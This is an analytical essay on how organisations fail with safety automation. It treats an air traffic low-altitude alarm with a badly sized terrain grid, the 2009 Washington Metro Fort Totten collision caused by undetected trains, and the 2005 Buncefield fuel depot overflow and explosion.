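The MSAW alarm needed a terrain grid, and the manufacturer reused one that Deltasky had specified for a weather function, judging it good enough. The grid had ten by ten cells, each 8 by 8 nautical miles, so 100 minimum altitudes had to cover an area 80 nautical miles across.

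Suppose a hill five miles to one side of an approach path rises 1,500 feet above the runway, and engineers want aircraft to clear it by 500 feet. In a grid with eight-mile cells, the hill and most of the approach path can fall into the same cell, which then has a minimum altitude of 2,000 feet above the runway. Aircraft on final approach normally descend at about three degrees, or roughly 320 feet per nautical mile, so every aircraft flying a correct approach would go below 2,000 feet about six miles from the runway and set off the alarm.

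If the cells are one mile wide, the hill gets its own cell. The ground under the approach path may rise only 100 feet above the runway, which gives those cells a minimum of 600 feet, and a normal approach stays above that until the last two miles. Engineers still have to inhibit the alarm or apply other rules over those two miles, because every landing aircraft must descend below the minimum. With the coarse grid they would have to do so over the last six miles, which would include the point about three miles from the runway where the Korean Air jet hit the hill at Guam.

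Deltasky's MSAW went into service in May 2004. Controllers reported an alert for almost every aircraft on final approach, and they could not silence one with a single click. They asked senior management to turn the alarm off. By then the manufacturer had finished its work and left, and Deltasky's engineers found they lacked the access, tools and knowledge to tune the alarm themselves. The contract had not included training. When Rozzi visited in 2009, Deltasky still had no MSAW and was working with another manufacturer on a new set of safety nets.

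Deltasky's managers responded to their controllers within weeks, while the FAA and the NTSB exchanged letters for 25 years. But their response left the controllers without any low-altitude warning for at least five years. When Deltasky signed the contract, neither company had realized that the grid was too coarse. Other organizations knew the general problem well, and Alphasky had been working on it for about a decade. But SPIN, EUROCONTROL's group of safety net specialists, only began reviewing European installations in 2004 and developing guidance in 2005, which was too late for Deltasky's first attempt.

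Rozzi, Amaldi and Kirwan (2009), in *Identifying how automation can lose its intended benefit along the development process*, planned to look for points where production pressure had pulled a project away from its original safety purpose. Deltasky does not quite fit that plan, since it had no original safety purpose for the alarm. It adopted the alarm because its equipment was out of date and other providers had one, and its staff learned what an MSAW was for after they had installed it.

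### Alphasky's own false start

The fieldwork originally covered four service providers, and earlier publications from it make Alphasky look less exceptional. Rozzi, Amaldi and Kirwan (2011) report in *IT innovation and its organizational conditions in safety critical domains* that none of the four accepted the alarm immediately. Rozzi wrote in *Applying the Resilience Engineering and Management Perspective* (2012) that the first version produced a high rate of nuisance alerts everywhere, including at a large pioneer that had developed the alarm with its national manufacturer, a description that matches Alphasky.

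The providers differed in how they recovered. The pioneer had its own researchers and could carry lessons from one version to the next. A medium-sized provider hired staff who already had the expertise and bought its alarm from the pioneer's manufacturer. Its system ended up as well regarded as the pioneer's. Another provider was improving its alarm with help from EUROCONTROL, and the last had removed its alarm. In at least two cases, managers had set the launch date before a period of heavy traffic, without any test of whether the alarm suited the controllers' work.

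The 2012 paper also states that none of the four had a formal rationale for installing the alarm or for its role. This is hard to reconcile with the thesis, which lists Alphasky's clear purpose and early choice of role among the reasons for its success. Rozzi may have obtained more documents later, or may have meant something stricter by a formal rationale. Either way, the evidence that Alphasky did better because it thought more clearly at the start is fairly weak. A better-supported explanation is that Alphasky had the people, tools and time to fix a bad first version, and Deltasky had none of these.

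### The framework

*Organizational and Inter-Organizational Precursors to Problematic Automation in Safety Critical Domains* (Rozzi and Amaldi, 2012) names two kinds of precursor, and the framework in the thesis contains both. The service provider's assumptions and capability are organizational precursors, while its control over quality is inter-organizational because it depends on dealings with the manufacturer.

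| Precursor | What it includes | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about the automation | What the automation is for and how operators should use it | American letters and both European providers |
| | Which problems it may cause for operators, and how serious they are | American letters and both European providers |
| Capability to handle its problems | A repeatable process for tuning it at each site | Alphasky |
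| | Involvement of operators, including attention to the problems they report | Alphasky, extended by the expert panel |
| | Software tools for monitoring and improving it | Alphasky |
| | A permanent team responsible for it | Alphasky, made a separate item by the panel |
| | Continuing support from senior managers | Expert panel |
| | Performance measures specific to the automation | Expert panel |
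| Control at the boundary with the manufacturer | Ways of making sure that the product suits the provider's own operations | Both European providers |

Rozzi distinguishes two forms of control over the manufacturer. Alphasky relied on written requirements, and Deltasky relied on trust. Rozzi claims only that a buyer who relies on trust may not discover a poor fit until the manufacturer has met its obligations and left.

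### What the experts changed

For the third study, Rozzi presented a draft of the framework at a SPIN meeting in Brussels in May 2013. Eleven specialists from EUROCONTROL, service providers, consultancies, manufacturers and the European regulator discussed it for 40 minutes and later returned questionnaires. They averaged about ten years' experience with safety nets. They supported the parts on assumptions and on manufacturers without asking for changes but found the description of capability too narrow, so Rozzi expanded it from three components to six.

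The experts' stories are often more informative than the categories drawn from them. At one provider, managers asked controllers to report every unwanted, missing or late alert, but did nothing with the reports. The controllers stopped writing them, and the managers took the silence to mean the alarms were well tuned. At another control center, consultants offered advice on reducing nuisance alerts from the conflict alarm, then learned that management regarded every alert as a controller's mistake. Another provider counted 3,000 alerts in a week and judged this acceptable without comparing the figure with anyone else's.

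These stories explain why the panel wanted operators to stay involved after installation and wanted specific measures of performance. They also fit Reason's argument that managers get poor feedback about safety, since in the first story the managers' own inaction caused the silence that reassured them.

One expert had seen at least three providers and a military control center leave the setup to the manufacturer. Others said that large providers had the same problem when they always bought from one national manufacturer, because it had little reason to change a poor product. But Alphasky also worked with its national manufacturer, so the arrangement can turn out well if the buyer knows what to ask for.

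A first-time buyer may not know what to require. One expert said it is difficult to write clear requirements "in a vacuum of experience", and others recommended a long partnership in which the manufacturer's engineers spend time at the control center and teach its staff to tune the alarm. Even if Deltasky's managers had insisted on written requirements in 2003, they might well have specified the wrong grid, because nobody there knew that cell size mattered. Control over the manufacturer depends on the capability to judge what it delivers, so the framework's parts are less separate than the table suggests.

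### How much the evidence can carry

The account of Deltasky's alarm is convincing because a grid that coarse would produce the alerts that controllers described, and the project manager had no obvious motive to invent an embarrassing contract. It is much less certain that the framework identifies what separates good providers from bad ones.

Rozzi chose the two companies because one had a good reputation for its MSAW and the other had struggled, and then looked back for the reasons, so almost any difference between them could look like a cause. Alphasky was more than five times as large, and by 2009 it had been improving its alarm for about fifteen years, whereas Deltasky's record consisted of one month in 2004. The account of Deltasky also rests on only six interviews, two of them with controllers. Rozzi acknowledges having heard little from manufacturers and senior managers. This matters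 most for the claims about contracts, since the supplier that reused the weather grid might have given a different account.

One person coded all the material, because the project could not pay for a second coder. Rozzi reviewed the categories at least three times, a month or more apart, checked them with a supervisor, and sent the visit reports back to participants to correct. These precautions catch factual errors, but they cannot show whether another researcher would have found the same categories. Rozzi's categories changed from four in the 2012 version, including one about how organizations debate safety problems, to three in the thesis.

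The expert panel was not an independent test either. Its members came from the SPIN network, which had given Rozzi access to both companies and had advised Deltasky after its failure. EUROCONTROL had funded the first three years of the doctorate. The experts also saw the framework before they described their experiences, which would have encouraged them to recall cases that fit it. In 2009, Rozzi and colleagues had planned a more demanding test, in which they would try out their principles on a live MSAW installation or another system.

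Above all, Rozzi did not measure safety. The thesis does not compare nuisance alert rates, missed alerts, response times or accidents at the two providers. Alphasky's controllers said they liked the alarm and found it useful, for example when a pilot misheard an altitude or when heavy traffic cluttered the display. This is good evidence that an organization can make the alarm tolerable, which the American record might lead one to doubt, but it is unknown whether the alarm prevented any crashes.

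### Automation policy at NATS

*An Organizational Study into the Concept of Automation* (Amaldi and Smoker, 2013) examined assumptions about automation in general at NATS, the main British provider. Amaldi and Smoker asked whether NATS had an automation policy, meaning a stated rationale for automating, with plans that take account of the wider consequences. In December 2011 they sent a survey mainly to NATS officials, whose answers yielded 14 statements of problems. About 70 people from NATS and other industries discussed the subject at a workshop in April 2012. In one exercise, participants considered how to make automation less safe so that they could reverse the answers. In July about 25 people ranked the 14 problems.

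NATS had no agreed vision of what automation was for, and this was the only problem the participants judged to need immediate action, though they considered all the problems a priority. Staff also reported that unstated assumptions about how to divide work between controllers and machines were already shaping projects. Another worry was that controllers would soon be unable to return to manual working if the automation failed. Among the April workshop's suggestions, defining the controller's future role received the most votes, with 15.

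This resembles Rozzi's point about assumptions, and it comes from a large, experienced organization, so confusion about the purpose of automation is probably not limited to small buyers like Deltasky. But the survey listed "scope and vision" as the first of three themes to think about, so it is less surprising that a missing vision ranked first. The study is also not independent of Rozzi's work, because Amaldi was one of Rozzi's supervisors, and Smoker worked for NATS. Amaldi and Smoker conclude that organizations cannot handle such problems without a general policy, but they present this as a working hypothesis and did not trace any particular fault in a NATS system to the lack of such a policy.

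According to GATCO, the British air traffic controllers' association, Britain's aviation regulator published guidance soon afterward, in February 2016, on fitting automation to the people who use it. GATCO says the guidance followed nine meetings of a working group and that NATS and EUROCONTROL both endorsed it. The guidance deals with the same problem as Rozzi's framework but does not test the framework.

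Rozzi suggested turning the framework into a checklist for auditing service providers, and proposed two ways to test whether it helps. Researchers could apply it to an old failure and see whether they learn anything new, or compare a project that uses it with a similar one that does not. Nobody appears to have published either test.

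## The Washington Metro collision at Fort Totten, 2009

On the Washington Metro, automation drove the trains while an operator in the cab monitored it, whereas the low-altitude warning only advises a controller. On June 22, 2009, near Fort Totten station, the automation drove one train into the back of another that had stopped. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and 52 went to the hospital. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traced the crash to a stretch of track where the control system had failed to detect almost every train for five days. The transit authority (WMATA) had known since 2005 that this type of failure could happen.

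### How the system lost a train

Metrorail's designers divided the track into blocks, each with its own track circuit. A transmitter at one end of the block sends a coded audio-frequency signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. While the signal arrives, it holds up a relay, and the control system treats the block as vacant. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay drops and the system treats the block as occupied. Engineers call this design fail-safe because a broken wire or dead transmitter also makes the relay drop, which at worst stops trains unnecessarily.

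The system then works out how fast each train may go and sends it a speed command through the rails. It sends these commands only to occupied blocks, and a train that receives none must stop. This precaution becomes dangerous if the system reads an occupied block as vacant. The undetected train gets no commands and stops, while the train behind it gets permission to enter the block.

At Fort Totten, the false reading came from electronic modules in the station's control room. The amplifier in the block's transmitter produced stray pulses, a fault called parasitic oscillation. The pulses traveled through the metal equipment rack to the receiver without reaching the rails. They resembled the coded signal closely enough to keep the relay energized while a train was diverting the real signal. Detection failed with the transmitter at 55% power, its setting on the day of the crash, but not in tests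 at 30% and 60%.

On the usual timetable, more than a thousand inbound trains would have crossed this 738-foot block in the five days before the crash. Nearly all of them lost their speed commands there, coasted into the next block and got them back. On the afternoon of June 22, train 214 was close behind another train, and its operator was driving manually at about 25 mph when the commands disappeared. The six-car train, about 450 feet long, stopped entirely inside the block. Train 112, running automatically behind it, had also stopped. About 17 seconds later, the system sent train 112 a speed command of 55 mph, and it accelerated toward train 214.

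### What WMATA learned at Rosslyn

On June 7, 2005, a wrongly routed train caused a backup in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn stations. One train stopped in a 900-foot block that failed to detect it. The operator of the next train saw that the automation was not slowing his or her train and stopped about 50 feet short of the one ahead. When the waiting trains moved up, this second train stopped in the same block, and the operator behind it had to use the emergency brakes, stopping about 20 feet short of it.

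WMATA's signal engineers learned of this by chance. One of them, who was working on another fault, overheard someone mention emergency braking in the tunnel and asked for the data. Three engineers established that the block had failed to detect a train and immediately arranged for staff to keep trains apart there. They suspected a short between two cables, but when they cut a cable tie to investigate, the block began detecting trains again. WMATA replaced all of the circuit's components without finding a definite cause.

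One engineer kept the old modules and noticed noise on the signal, but his spectrum analyzer could not measure frequencies high enough to show parasitic oscillation. Investigators tested the modules in August 2009 and found oscillation similar to that at Fort Totten. The block had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988, when the surviving records begin.

The engineers had not found the cause, but they found a way to detect the failure. Technicians test a block by laying a shunt across the rails, a conductor that imitates a train's axle. Since 1982, WMATA had required one shunt near the transmitter. Engineers had learned at Rosslyn that a faulty circuit could pass this test and still miss a train in the middle of the block, so a bulletin of June 19, 2005, added a shunt there. A bulletin in October 2006 required three shunts when crews installed components from a different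 manufacturer.

Four years later, investigators interviewed five signal technicians and a supervisor who had all worked for Metrorail at the time of the Rosslyn incident. None of them knew about the 2005 bulletin. The supervisor knew about the 2006 bulletin but thought it covered only a special type of component. Employees were supposed to sign for bulletins, but WMATA kept the signature sheets for only two years and could not show who had received the 2005 and 2006 bulletins. WMATA had introduced the signature rule after a 1996 collision, when the NTSB criticized how it passed information to staff. The NTSB had accepted the rule as a solution, but nobody checked whether technicians worked differently after receiving a bulletin. The 1982 instruction stayed in force, and the form for recording the test had boxes for a shunt at either end but none for the middle. A new instruction requiring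 three shunts was still a draft when the trains collided.

The engineers had also written a program, called the loss-of-shunt tool, that searched past records for trains that seemed to leave a block too soon. They ran it weekly for about a year, then gave it to the maintenance department and advised running it monthly on three hours of peak traffic. Some managers said the department was doing this, but WMATA found no records of it.

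A monthly check would have had only about a one-in-six chance of falling in the five days before the crash. It would have had many more chances to catch the fault in another block near Fort Totten, which repeatedly failed to detect trains from December 2007 until August 2009. Technicians had noticed that fault too. They logged on December 24, 2007, that the block did not respond to a train standing in it, and in January they took it out of service. They put an old component back, adjusted the circuit and passed it as working, but the failures continued.

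### The work before the crash

In the early hours of June 17, 2009, a WMATA crew replaced an impedance bond in the block where the trains would later collide. The bond is the device between the rails that feeds the signal into them. To make the relay lift, the crew had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. The block then started "bobbing," the staff's word for flickering between vacant and occupied when no train is there.

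The crew leader told investigators that they had tried three shunts and that the block had detected them all. In the NTSB's tests, the block consistently failed to detect a shunt in the middle, so the investigators doubted that the crew had put one there. On their supervisor's instructions, the crew stayed to watch two trains pass. They noticed no problem, although the records show that the block failed to detect the first train. Just before 6 a.m. they reported the bobbing to the maintenance control center and went off duty.

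The center opened a work order, but nobody acted on it. Senior maintenance managers reviewed a list of incident tickets, and this work order had no ticket, so they never saw it. Within about a day, another crew on a routine inspection also saw the block bobbing. They laid one shunt near the transmitter, where detection still worked, and concluded that the block was safe. They had not heard of the work order and assumed that the first crew would come back. WMATA had scheduled the block's old modules to be replaced in the week of June 22, the week of the crash.

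### Eight thousand alarms a week

The computer in Metrorail's control center raised an alarm when a block read as occupied with no train nearby, or as vacant when a train should have been in it. The NTSB reported about 5,000 false-occupancy and 3,000 false-vacancy alarms every week, or one every 76 seconds on average. About 100 of the system's 3,000 track circuits caused most of them.

A track block that falsely reads occupied delays trains, while one that falsely reads vacant can cause a collision. WMATA classed the alarms for both faults as minor because a bobbing block, which flickers between occupied and vacant, set off long runs of both alarms. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. Bobbing blocks also created more than 1,000 "ghost trains" a week on the controllers' screens. The software removed these by deleting, without an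 alarm, any train whose blocks had all read vacant for 30 seconds. A real train that the track circuits had stopped detecting could disappear from the screen in the same way.

The NTSB concluded that the alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, who could not have been expected to foresee the collision. It had no direct evidence of desensitization, and the cry-wolf studies of air traffic controllers only weakly support its conclusion. But even if the controllers were not desensitized, they could hardly have done better, because they had no clear instructions for responding to these alarms and the display soon returned to normal without any action from them.

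The evidence that maintenance staff had grown used to the faults is stronger, because two crews saw this block malfunction and left it in service. The supervisor of the crew that replaced the bond knew of no case of technicians shutting down a block for bobbing or for failing a test, and said, "The mentality now is move trains." WMATA prioritized faults that delayed trains.

Normalization of deviance describes well how WMATA came to accept bobbing, which had delayed trains for years without hurting anyone. It fits the loss of detection less well, because the engineers at Rosslyn had recognized that danger immediately and written a test for it. WMATA failed to pass on what they had learned.

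### Two manufacturers and one faulty circuit

The block's modules came from General Railway Signal, which Alstom later acquired, and its new bond came from Union Switch & Signal. WMATA was replacing the older equipment in stages. Its own crews installed the bonds before a contractor installed the matching modules, so some blocks temporarily ran on equipment from both manufacturers.

In a September 2004 letter, Alstom advised its customers not to combine its components with those of other companies. An Alstom manager had asked for the letter to mention track circuits because of WMATA's plans. But the letter gave no details about these components, and the WMATA manager on its distribution list could not remember receiving it. When the Alstom manager and a WMATA engineer later discussed mixing components, neither mentioned the letter, though the Alstom manager said he could not recommend equipment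 he did not know. WMATA's technicians were also suspicious, because they often had trouble after replacing a bond.

The NTSB found that the mixture of equipment had not caused the crash. The modules oscillated whichever bond investigators connected to them. WMATA later found similar oscillation in 82 other circuits, all with only General Railway Signal equipment, while 26 circuits with mixed equipment showed no loss of detection. The new bond mattered because it led the crew to raise the power, which made the stray pulses strong enough to hold up the relay. The new power setting was well within the equipment's permitted range. Compatibility may have been what Turner called a decoy problem, since WMATA's engineers tested the new bonds with the old modules but did not check the modules for oscillation.

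Alstom knew that its modules could produce a continuous form of parasitic oscillation, which it considered harmless. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had tested new modules for the pulsed form. Alstom's maintenance schedule covered voltages and frequencies but did not include a detailed check of the signal's shape, so a technician could follow it exactly and miss the fault. WMATA had consulted Alstom's engineers after the Rosslyn incident, so both organizations knew that a track circuit had failed to detect trains for reasons they could not establish. WMATA depended on Alstom to explain the fault, but it could use the middle-shunt test without an explanation.

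### Oversight and safety culture

Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia set up the Tri-State Oversight Committee in 1997 to oversee Metrorail's safety. Before the crash, it met four times a year, and only one of its six members worked for it full time. Members needed WMATA's permission to enter its property. They could ask WMATA to correct a problem but could not compel it to. In February 2010, the committee still had 48 corrective action plans open, including two from Rosslyn. The Federal Transit Administration funded public transit but could not set or enforce general safety rules for it.

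The chairman of WMATA's board testified that the board relied on the general manager to raise safety issues and that "we don't second guess them on that." Three days after the crash, the board received a safety presentation on topics such as escalator injuries, derailments and door faults. The presentation left out the unfinished corrective plans, although WMATA's own safety plan required the general manager to report on them. Federal auditors later found that WMATA had reorganized its safety department six times since 2005 and had left a quarter of its jobs vacant.

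The NTSB listed WMATA's lack of a safety culture among the contributing causes. Following Reason's later work, it described a good safety culture as one in which people know the hazards, can report problems without unfair blame, and learn from what they hear. One of its examples of how WMATA fell short was the treatment of the operator of train 214, whom managers had taken off duty three times in August 2008 for stopping manually at stations. The operator did not trust the automation to line the train up with the platform. WMATA treated this as a disciplinary matter and did not ask whether the distrust was justified. The manual driving broke the rules, and the train stopped inside the faulty block because it was moving slowly, but any train slowing for traffic could have stopped there.

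Poor safety culture is an imprecise explanation, because investigators can find signs of it in almost any organization after a disaster. The missing box on the test form and the work order without a ticket explain more about this crash, and WMATA could have corrected both cheaply.

Three weeks after the crash, the NTSB urged WMATA to monitor its track circuits in real time, so that a lost train would set off an alert. In its final report it recommended that WMATA:

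- remove all modules of the type that had failed, and test regularly for oscillation in the meantime;
- make sure that employees received, understood and acted on technical bulletins;
- let employees report safety problems without punishment;
- replace its oldest cars, which had collapsed badly in an earlier collision and again at Fort Totten.

The NTSB also asked WMATA and Alstom to analyze how train detection could fail, which a 1980 fault tree for Metrorail had not covered. Its broadest recommendation was that the US Department of Transportation keep seeking legal power to set and enforce safety rules for transit systems.

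### What the operator could have done

The operator of train 112 had finished her training in February 2009. Until the stopped train came into view, she had no reason to suspect a fault. Trains often stopped behind other trains, and a new speed command normally meant the train ahead had moved on.

A curve and a fence blocked the operator's view of the stopped train. In tests, its back became partly visible from about 1,180 feet and fully visible from 470 feet. The NTSB calculated that if the operator had braked instantly at 470 feet, her train would still have hit the stopped train at about 24 mph. A delay of three seconds would have raised the speed to about 44 mph. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed, but the train had no data recorder, so they could not tell how quickly she had reacted. They concluded that she did not have enough time to stop once the other train was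 in full view.

That conclusion leaves out the seconds when the train was only partly visible. The NTSB's figures imply that a train doing 50 to 55 mph needed roughly 600 feet to stop, so the operator could have avoided the collision by braking within about seven seconds of the first glimpse. In that time she would have had to notice part of a train, realize it was stopped, and decide that the automation would not brake. Research on trust suggests that people are slow to detect failures in automation that has nearly always worked. The two operators at Rosslyn stopped in time, but with only 50 and 20 feet to spare.

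### The return of automatic operation

After the crash, WMATA ordered operators to drive all trains manually. This kept them more involved but did not fix the fault, which also affected manual trains because the same track circuits set their speed limits. An operator driving train 112 by hand would have received the same false permission to go 55 mph. According to Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns*, investigators cleared the automatic driving system, but WMATA left it off while dealing with other safety issues. That finding is accurate only for the equipment that drives the trains, since the equipment that detects them had failed.

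Manual driving lasted more than 15 years. By the time WMATA was ready to end it, Metrorail had a stronger overseer, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC). The WMSC enforces safety practices as well as reviewing them, according to NBC Washington's *Metro gets green light for automatic trains 15 years after deadly crash*. WMATA had to complete a safety certification, which the WMSC reviewed before agreeing to automatic operation on each line. The WMSC approved the Red Line, where the 2009 crash happened, on December 9, 2024, and automatic trains began carrying passengers there six days later.

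Some of these trains ran past their stopping points at stations. WMSC's *ATO Training Inspection* (2025) describes an unannounced visit to an operators' class that February to check that Metrorail was applying the countermeasures it had introduced on December 31. The old committee could not have made such a visit. In April the WMSC delayed the expansion to other lines. The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025) reports about 220 overruns on the Red Line between December and April, compared with 144 on the whole system in 2023. Some overruns were as short as a foot, so the count is a poor measure of how serious they were, but the increase was large enough to justify a delay.

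In May 2025 the WMSC approved extending automatic operation to the Green and Yellow Lines, as WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025) reported. WMSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the whole system has had automatic operation since June 2025. According to Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*, WMATA said it had seen no safety issues or red-signal violations in automatic operation since December 2024 and was restoring the original top speed of 75 mph. At that speed a train covers 470 feet in just over four seconds, compared with nearly six at 55 mph. Operators still sit in the cab, but where the view is as short as it was at Fort Totten, they would have even less chance of stopping in time if a track circuit failed to detect the train ahead.

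## The Buncefield fuel depot explosion, 2005

Each petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London, had two separate devices to prevent overfilling. Both failed on one tank in the early hours of Sunday, December 11, 2005. More than 250,000 liters of petrol overflowed and formed a vapor cloud about 360 meters across. The cloud exploded at 6:01 a.m., injuring more than 40 people and starting a fire that lasted five days. Nobody died, but the industrial estate next door would have been full of people on a weekday.

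Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and Environment Agency, which jointly regulate major accident hazards as the COMAH Competent Authority, published the fullest account of the causes, *Buncefield*, in 2011 after the criminal trials. Hertfordshire Oil Storage Limited (HOSL), a joint venture of Total and Chevron, was legally responsible for this part of the depot but had no employees, so Total's staff ran it. Motherwell Control Systems maintained the tank-level equipment. The operators were supervisors who controlled tank filling from a control room.

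### Two layers of protection

The first layer was an automatic gauge that measured the level in the tank and displayed it on a screen. It had three alarms: one that supervisors could set, a "high" alarm and a "high-high" alarm. When an alarm sounded, a supervisor was supposed to divert the petrol to another tank. But all three alarms used the gauge's reading, so if the reading stuck below the alarm levels, none could sound.

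The second layer was an independent high-level switch, set to trigger at a higher fuel level than the alarms. If the tank's floating lid rose far enough to lift a weight hanging from the switch, a magnet would move and trigger a circuit. The circuit would sound a separate alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines without any action by a supervisor.

The High Court judge David Steel (2009), in *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors*, reconstructed the night while deciding who should pay for the damage. On Saturday evening, supervisors directed a delivery of 8,400 cubic meters into Tank 912, which had room for only 4,971 below the high alarm, so somebody had to switch tanks before morning. Shortly after 3 a.m. the gauge stuck at 12.19 meters while the petrol kept rising. The petrol passed the level of the high alarm at about 3:29 and that of the high-high alarm at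 about 3:34, but neither alarm sounded. It then reached the switch, which also failed.

Steel estimated that the overflow began at 5:20, and the regulators estimated 5:37. Either way, a working high alarm would have given the supervisors at least nearly two hours to act. They learned of the leak at about 5:50, when a tanker driver reported a smell of petrol and a strange mist. One supervisor then diverted the wrong pipeline, so petrol continued to pour into Tank 912.

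### The gauge that kept sticking

Tank 912 returned to service after maintenance on August 31, 2005. Between then and the explosion, its gauge stuck 14 times, about once a week. Supervisors often freed it by "stowing" it, which meant raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called Motherwell, whose technicians dealt with the immediate problem but never established why the gauge stuck. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, Motherwell's staff did not ask why the depot kept calling them out.

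Stowing the gauge worked well enough to hide the pattern of failures. The depot had an electronic defect log, but supervisors did not use it consistently, especially for faults they could clear quickly. Shift handovers did not make up for this, because the handover form covered only one of the three pipelines and recorded the situation at the end of a shift, not what had gone wrong during it. Supervisors tried to allow 15 minutes for the handover but knew they were not paid for the time. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge had failed.

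Total had received a clearer warning in August 2003. The gauge on another tank stuck, and the petrol rose about four meters, past the high-high alarm, before the independent switch closed the valve. The two supervisors on duty were also on duty in December 2005. Site staff sent head office an incident report that named inadequate procedure as a factor, but head office did not react.

Total argued in court that the report would not have stood out at the time as it did in hindsight. That is a reasonable objection to many accident analyses, but it is weak here because Total's own safety rules required a full review after a near miss, and a manager had told site staff in 2003 that there had been a risk of a major accident. Steel accepted Chevron's description of the 2003 incident as a dress rehearsal for 2005. Because the switch had worked in 2003, the incident may also have made supervisors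 more confident that it would work again.

The depot could have reduced the danger without finding out why the gauge stuck. It had not upgraded to later versions of the gauge system, which could raise an alarm when the measured level did not match the filling data, such as when a tank was filling but its level appeared constant.

### The missing padlock

TAV Engineering made the switch on Tank 912. A technician tested it by lifting a lever, which moved the magnet as the rising lid would and set off the alarm. The same model could also detect a low level, which the technician tested by pushing the lever down. On a switch meant to detect a high level, a lowered lever disabled it. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in its horizontal working position. Without one, a technician could leave the lever down, or it could fall.

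A technician could therefore lift the lever, hear the alarm, record a successful test and leave the switch disabled. The next test would also succeed, because lifting the lever would set off the alarm again.

On TAV's earlier model, a notch helped hold the test lever in place, so the padlock was mainly extra security. TAV then changed the design so that only the padlock held the lever, but did not make this clear to its customers. It knew that hazardous sites used its switches, yet it did not ask what this one was for. Motherwell ordered the switch without the necessary technical data, and its staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering. They installed the switch without the padlock on July 1, 2004. Nobody at the depot knew that the padlock mattered. The depot's safety report called for a formal review whenever staff replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried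 one out. Like Deltasky, the depot relied on its supplier to know what it needed.

The depot's staff knew that these switches were often out of order. A broken cable prevented tests of Tank 912's previous switch in March 2003, and apparently still prevented them in May and July. By early April 2004 staff knew the switch was not working, but they kept using the tank for almost three months until Motherwell fitted the replacement. A busy tank next to it had no working switch for at least nine months. Normalization of deviance fits this history better than it fits the padlock, since a site manager had reminded head office in January 2002 that HSE required the switches to be live at all times.

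Wayne Vernon, a former HSE inspector, recalls in the Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Buncefield* (2025) that a surviving tank run by the same company had no padlock on its switch, while the switches on a different company's tanks across a fence all had padlocks. Vernon considers this a graphic demonstration of safety culture. The contrast may not show this, because Vernon arrived months after the explosion, and the neighbor might have fitted the padlocks in response to it. The neighbor might also have fitted them earlier to prevent tampering, without knowing their other function.

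### The supervisors' working conditions

Three pipelines supplied the depot, but the supervisors controlled only one, the Finaline. Staff elsewhere controlled the other two, including the one filling Tank 912, and the supervisors had no display showing whether those lines were running or how fast. They could estimate the flow from how fast a tank's level rose, but the estimate relied on the gauge and would be too low if the tank was also supplying road tankers. At 5:53 a.m. on the day of the explosion, the pipeline's controllers raised the flow into the overflowing tank by more than 60% without telling the depot.

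To stop either of these two lines in an emergency, a supervisor had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighboring site. Otherwise the supervisors depended on the high-level switch. Their screen showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. They also believed they had to give these lines priority over the Finaline, because the depot might have to pay a penalty for slowing them.

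The depot was handling four times as much fuel as in the late 1960s, partly because it had taken over the business of a Shell terminal that closed in 2002. Tank space was often short. Steel found that more than 20% of fills reached a high alarm. The American Petroleum Institute's guidance warned against using high-level alarms to control routine filling, but the depot had no written instructions telling supervisors what to do instead. Supervisors who waited for an alarm relied on a gauge they knew could stick. The screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and on the night of the explosion other windows covered the one for Tank 912.

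Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts with no fixed breaks, usually five shifts in a row, and with overtime they sometimes worked 84 hours in seven days. They resisted the hiring of another colleague because they would have lost overtime pay, and HOSL's board was slow to approve the post. Shortly before the explosion, the operations manager offered to resign because of the pressure.

Some supervisors had recognized that the equipment was unreliable, and one asked for a backup high-level switch. The supervisors also kept a small alarm clock in the control room, mainly to track deliveries on the Finaline but sometimes to remind them that a tank was nearly full. Fiona Macleod, writing in the Loss Prevention Bulletin, calls the clock a cry for help. It was also a sensible precaution, because it was the only warning in the room that did not depend on the gauge or the switch.

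Total argued that the supervisor responsible for the delivery normally did the job well and that his mind had wandered that night. Steel found no evidence of a one-off lapse and concluded that one cause of the explosion was the lack of a proper filling system, for which Total's head office was responsible. Total did not call any of the supervisors as witnesses, so Steel had to infer what they knew from records and other people's evidence. It remains unclear why the supervisor thought the Finaline was filling Tank 912. The evidence against the filling system is stronger, because the depot's data showed how often supervisors filled tanks up to the alarms.

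### How two layers became almost none

A designer might reasonably have expected the two layers to make an overflow very rare. Suppose the gauge sticks unnoticed during a fill once in ten years, and the switch also breaks once in ten years, with a monthly test to find the fault. The switch is then broken for an average of half a month in every 120, or about 0.4% of the time. The expected rate of overflows is 0.1 × 1/240 a year, or one in 2,400 years.

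The gauge on Tank 912 was sticking at a rate of about 50 times a year. If supervisors caught 49 of those failures in time, the switch would still have to prevent an overflow once a year. If technicians also left the lever down after half of the monthly tests, the switch would be out of order half the time, even though it passed every test.

| Gauge sticks unnoticed | Switch out of order 0.4% of the time | Switch out of order half the time |
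|---|---|---|
| Once in ten years | One overflow in 2,400 years | One overflow in 20 years |
| Once a year | One overflow in 240 years | One overflow in 2 years |

The supervisors' success rate and the share of bad tests are invented, so the table does not estimate the real risk at Buncefield. It shows how two layers can lose nearly all their value even if their faults are unconnected, as long as each fault goes unnoticed long enough to overlap with the other. At Buncefield the faults were also connected, because Motherwell maintained both devices and the depot's poor fault records hid the condition of both.

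### Convictions and lessons

In July 2010 a court in St Albans sentenced five companies. Total had pleaded guilty to failing to protect its employees and the public and to polluting water. The court found HOSL guilty of failing to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents, and HOSL admitted a pollution offense. British Pipeline Agency, which ran the neighboring site, admitted similar offenses. The court also convicted Motherwell and TAV of failing to protect the public.

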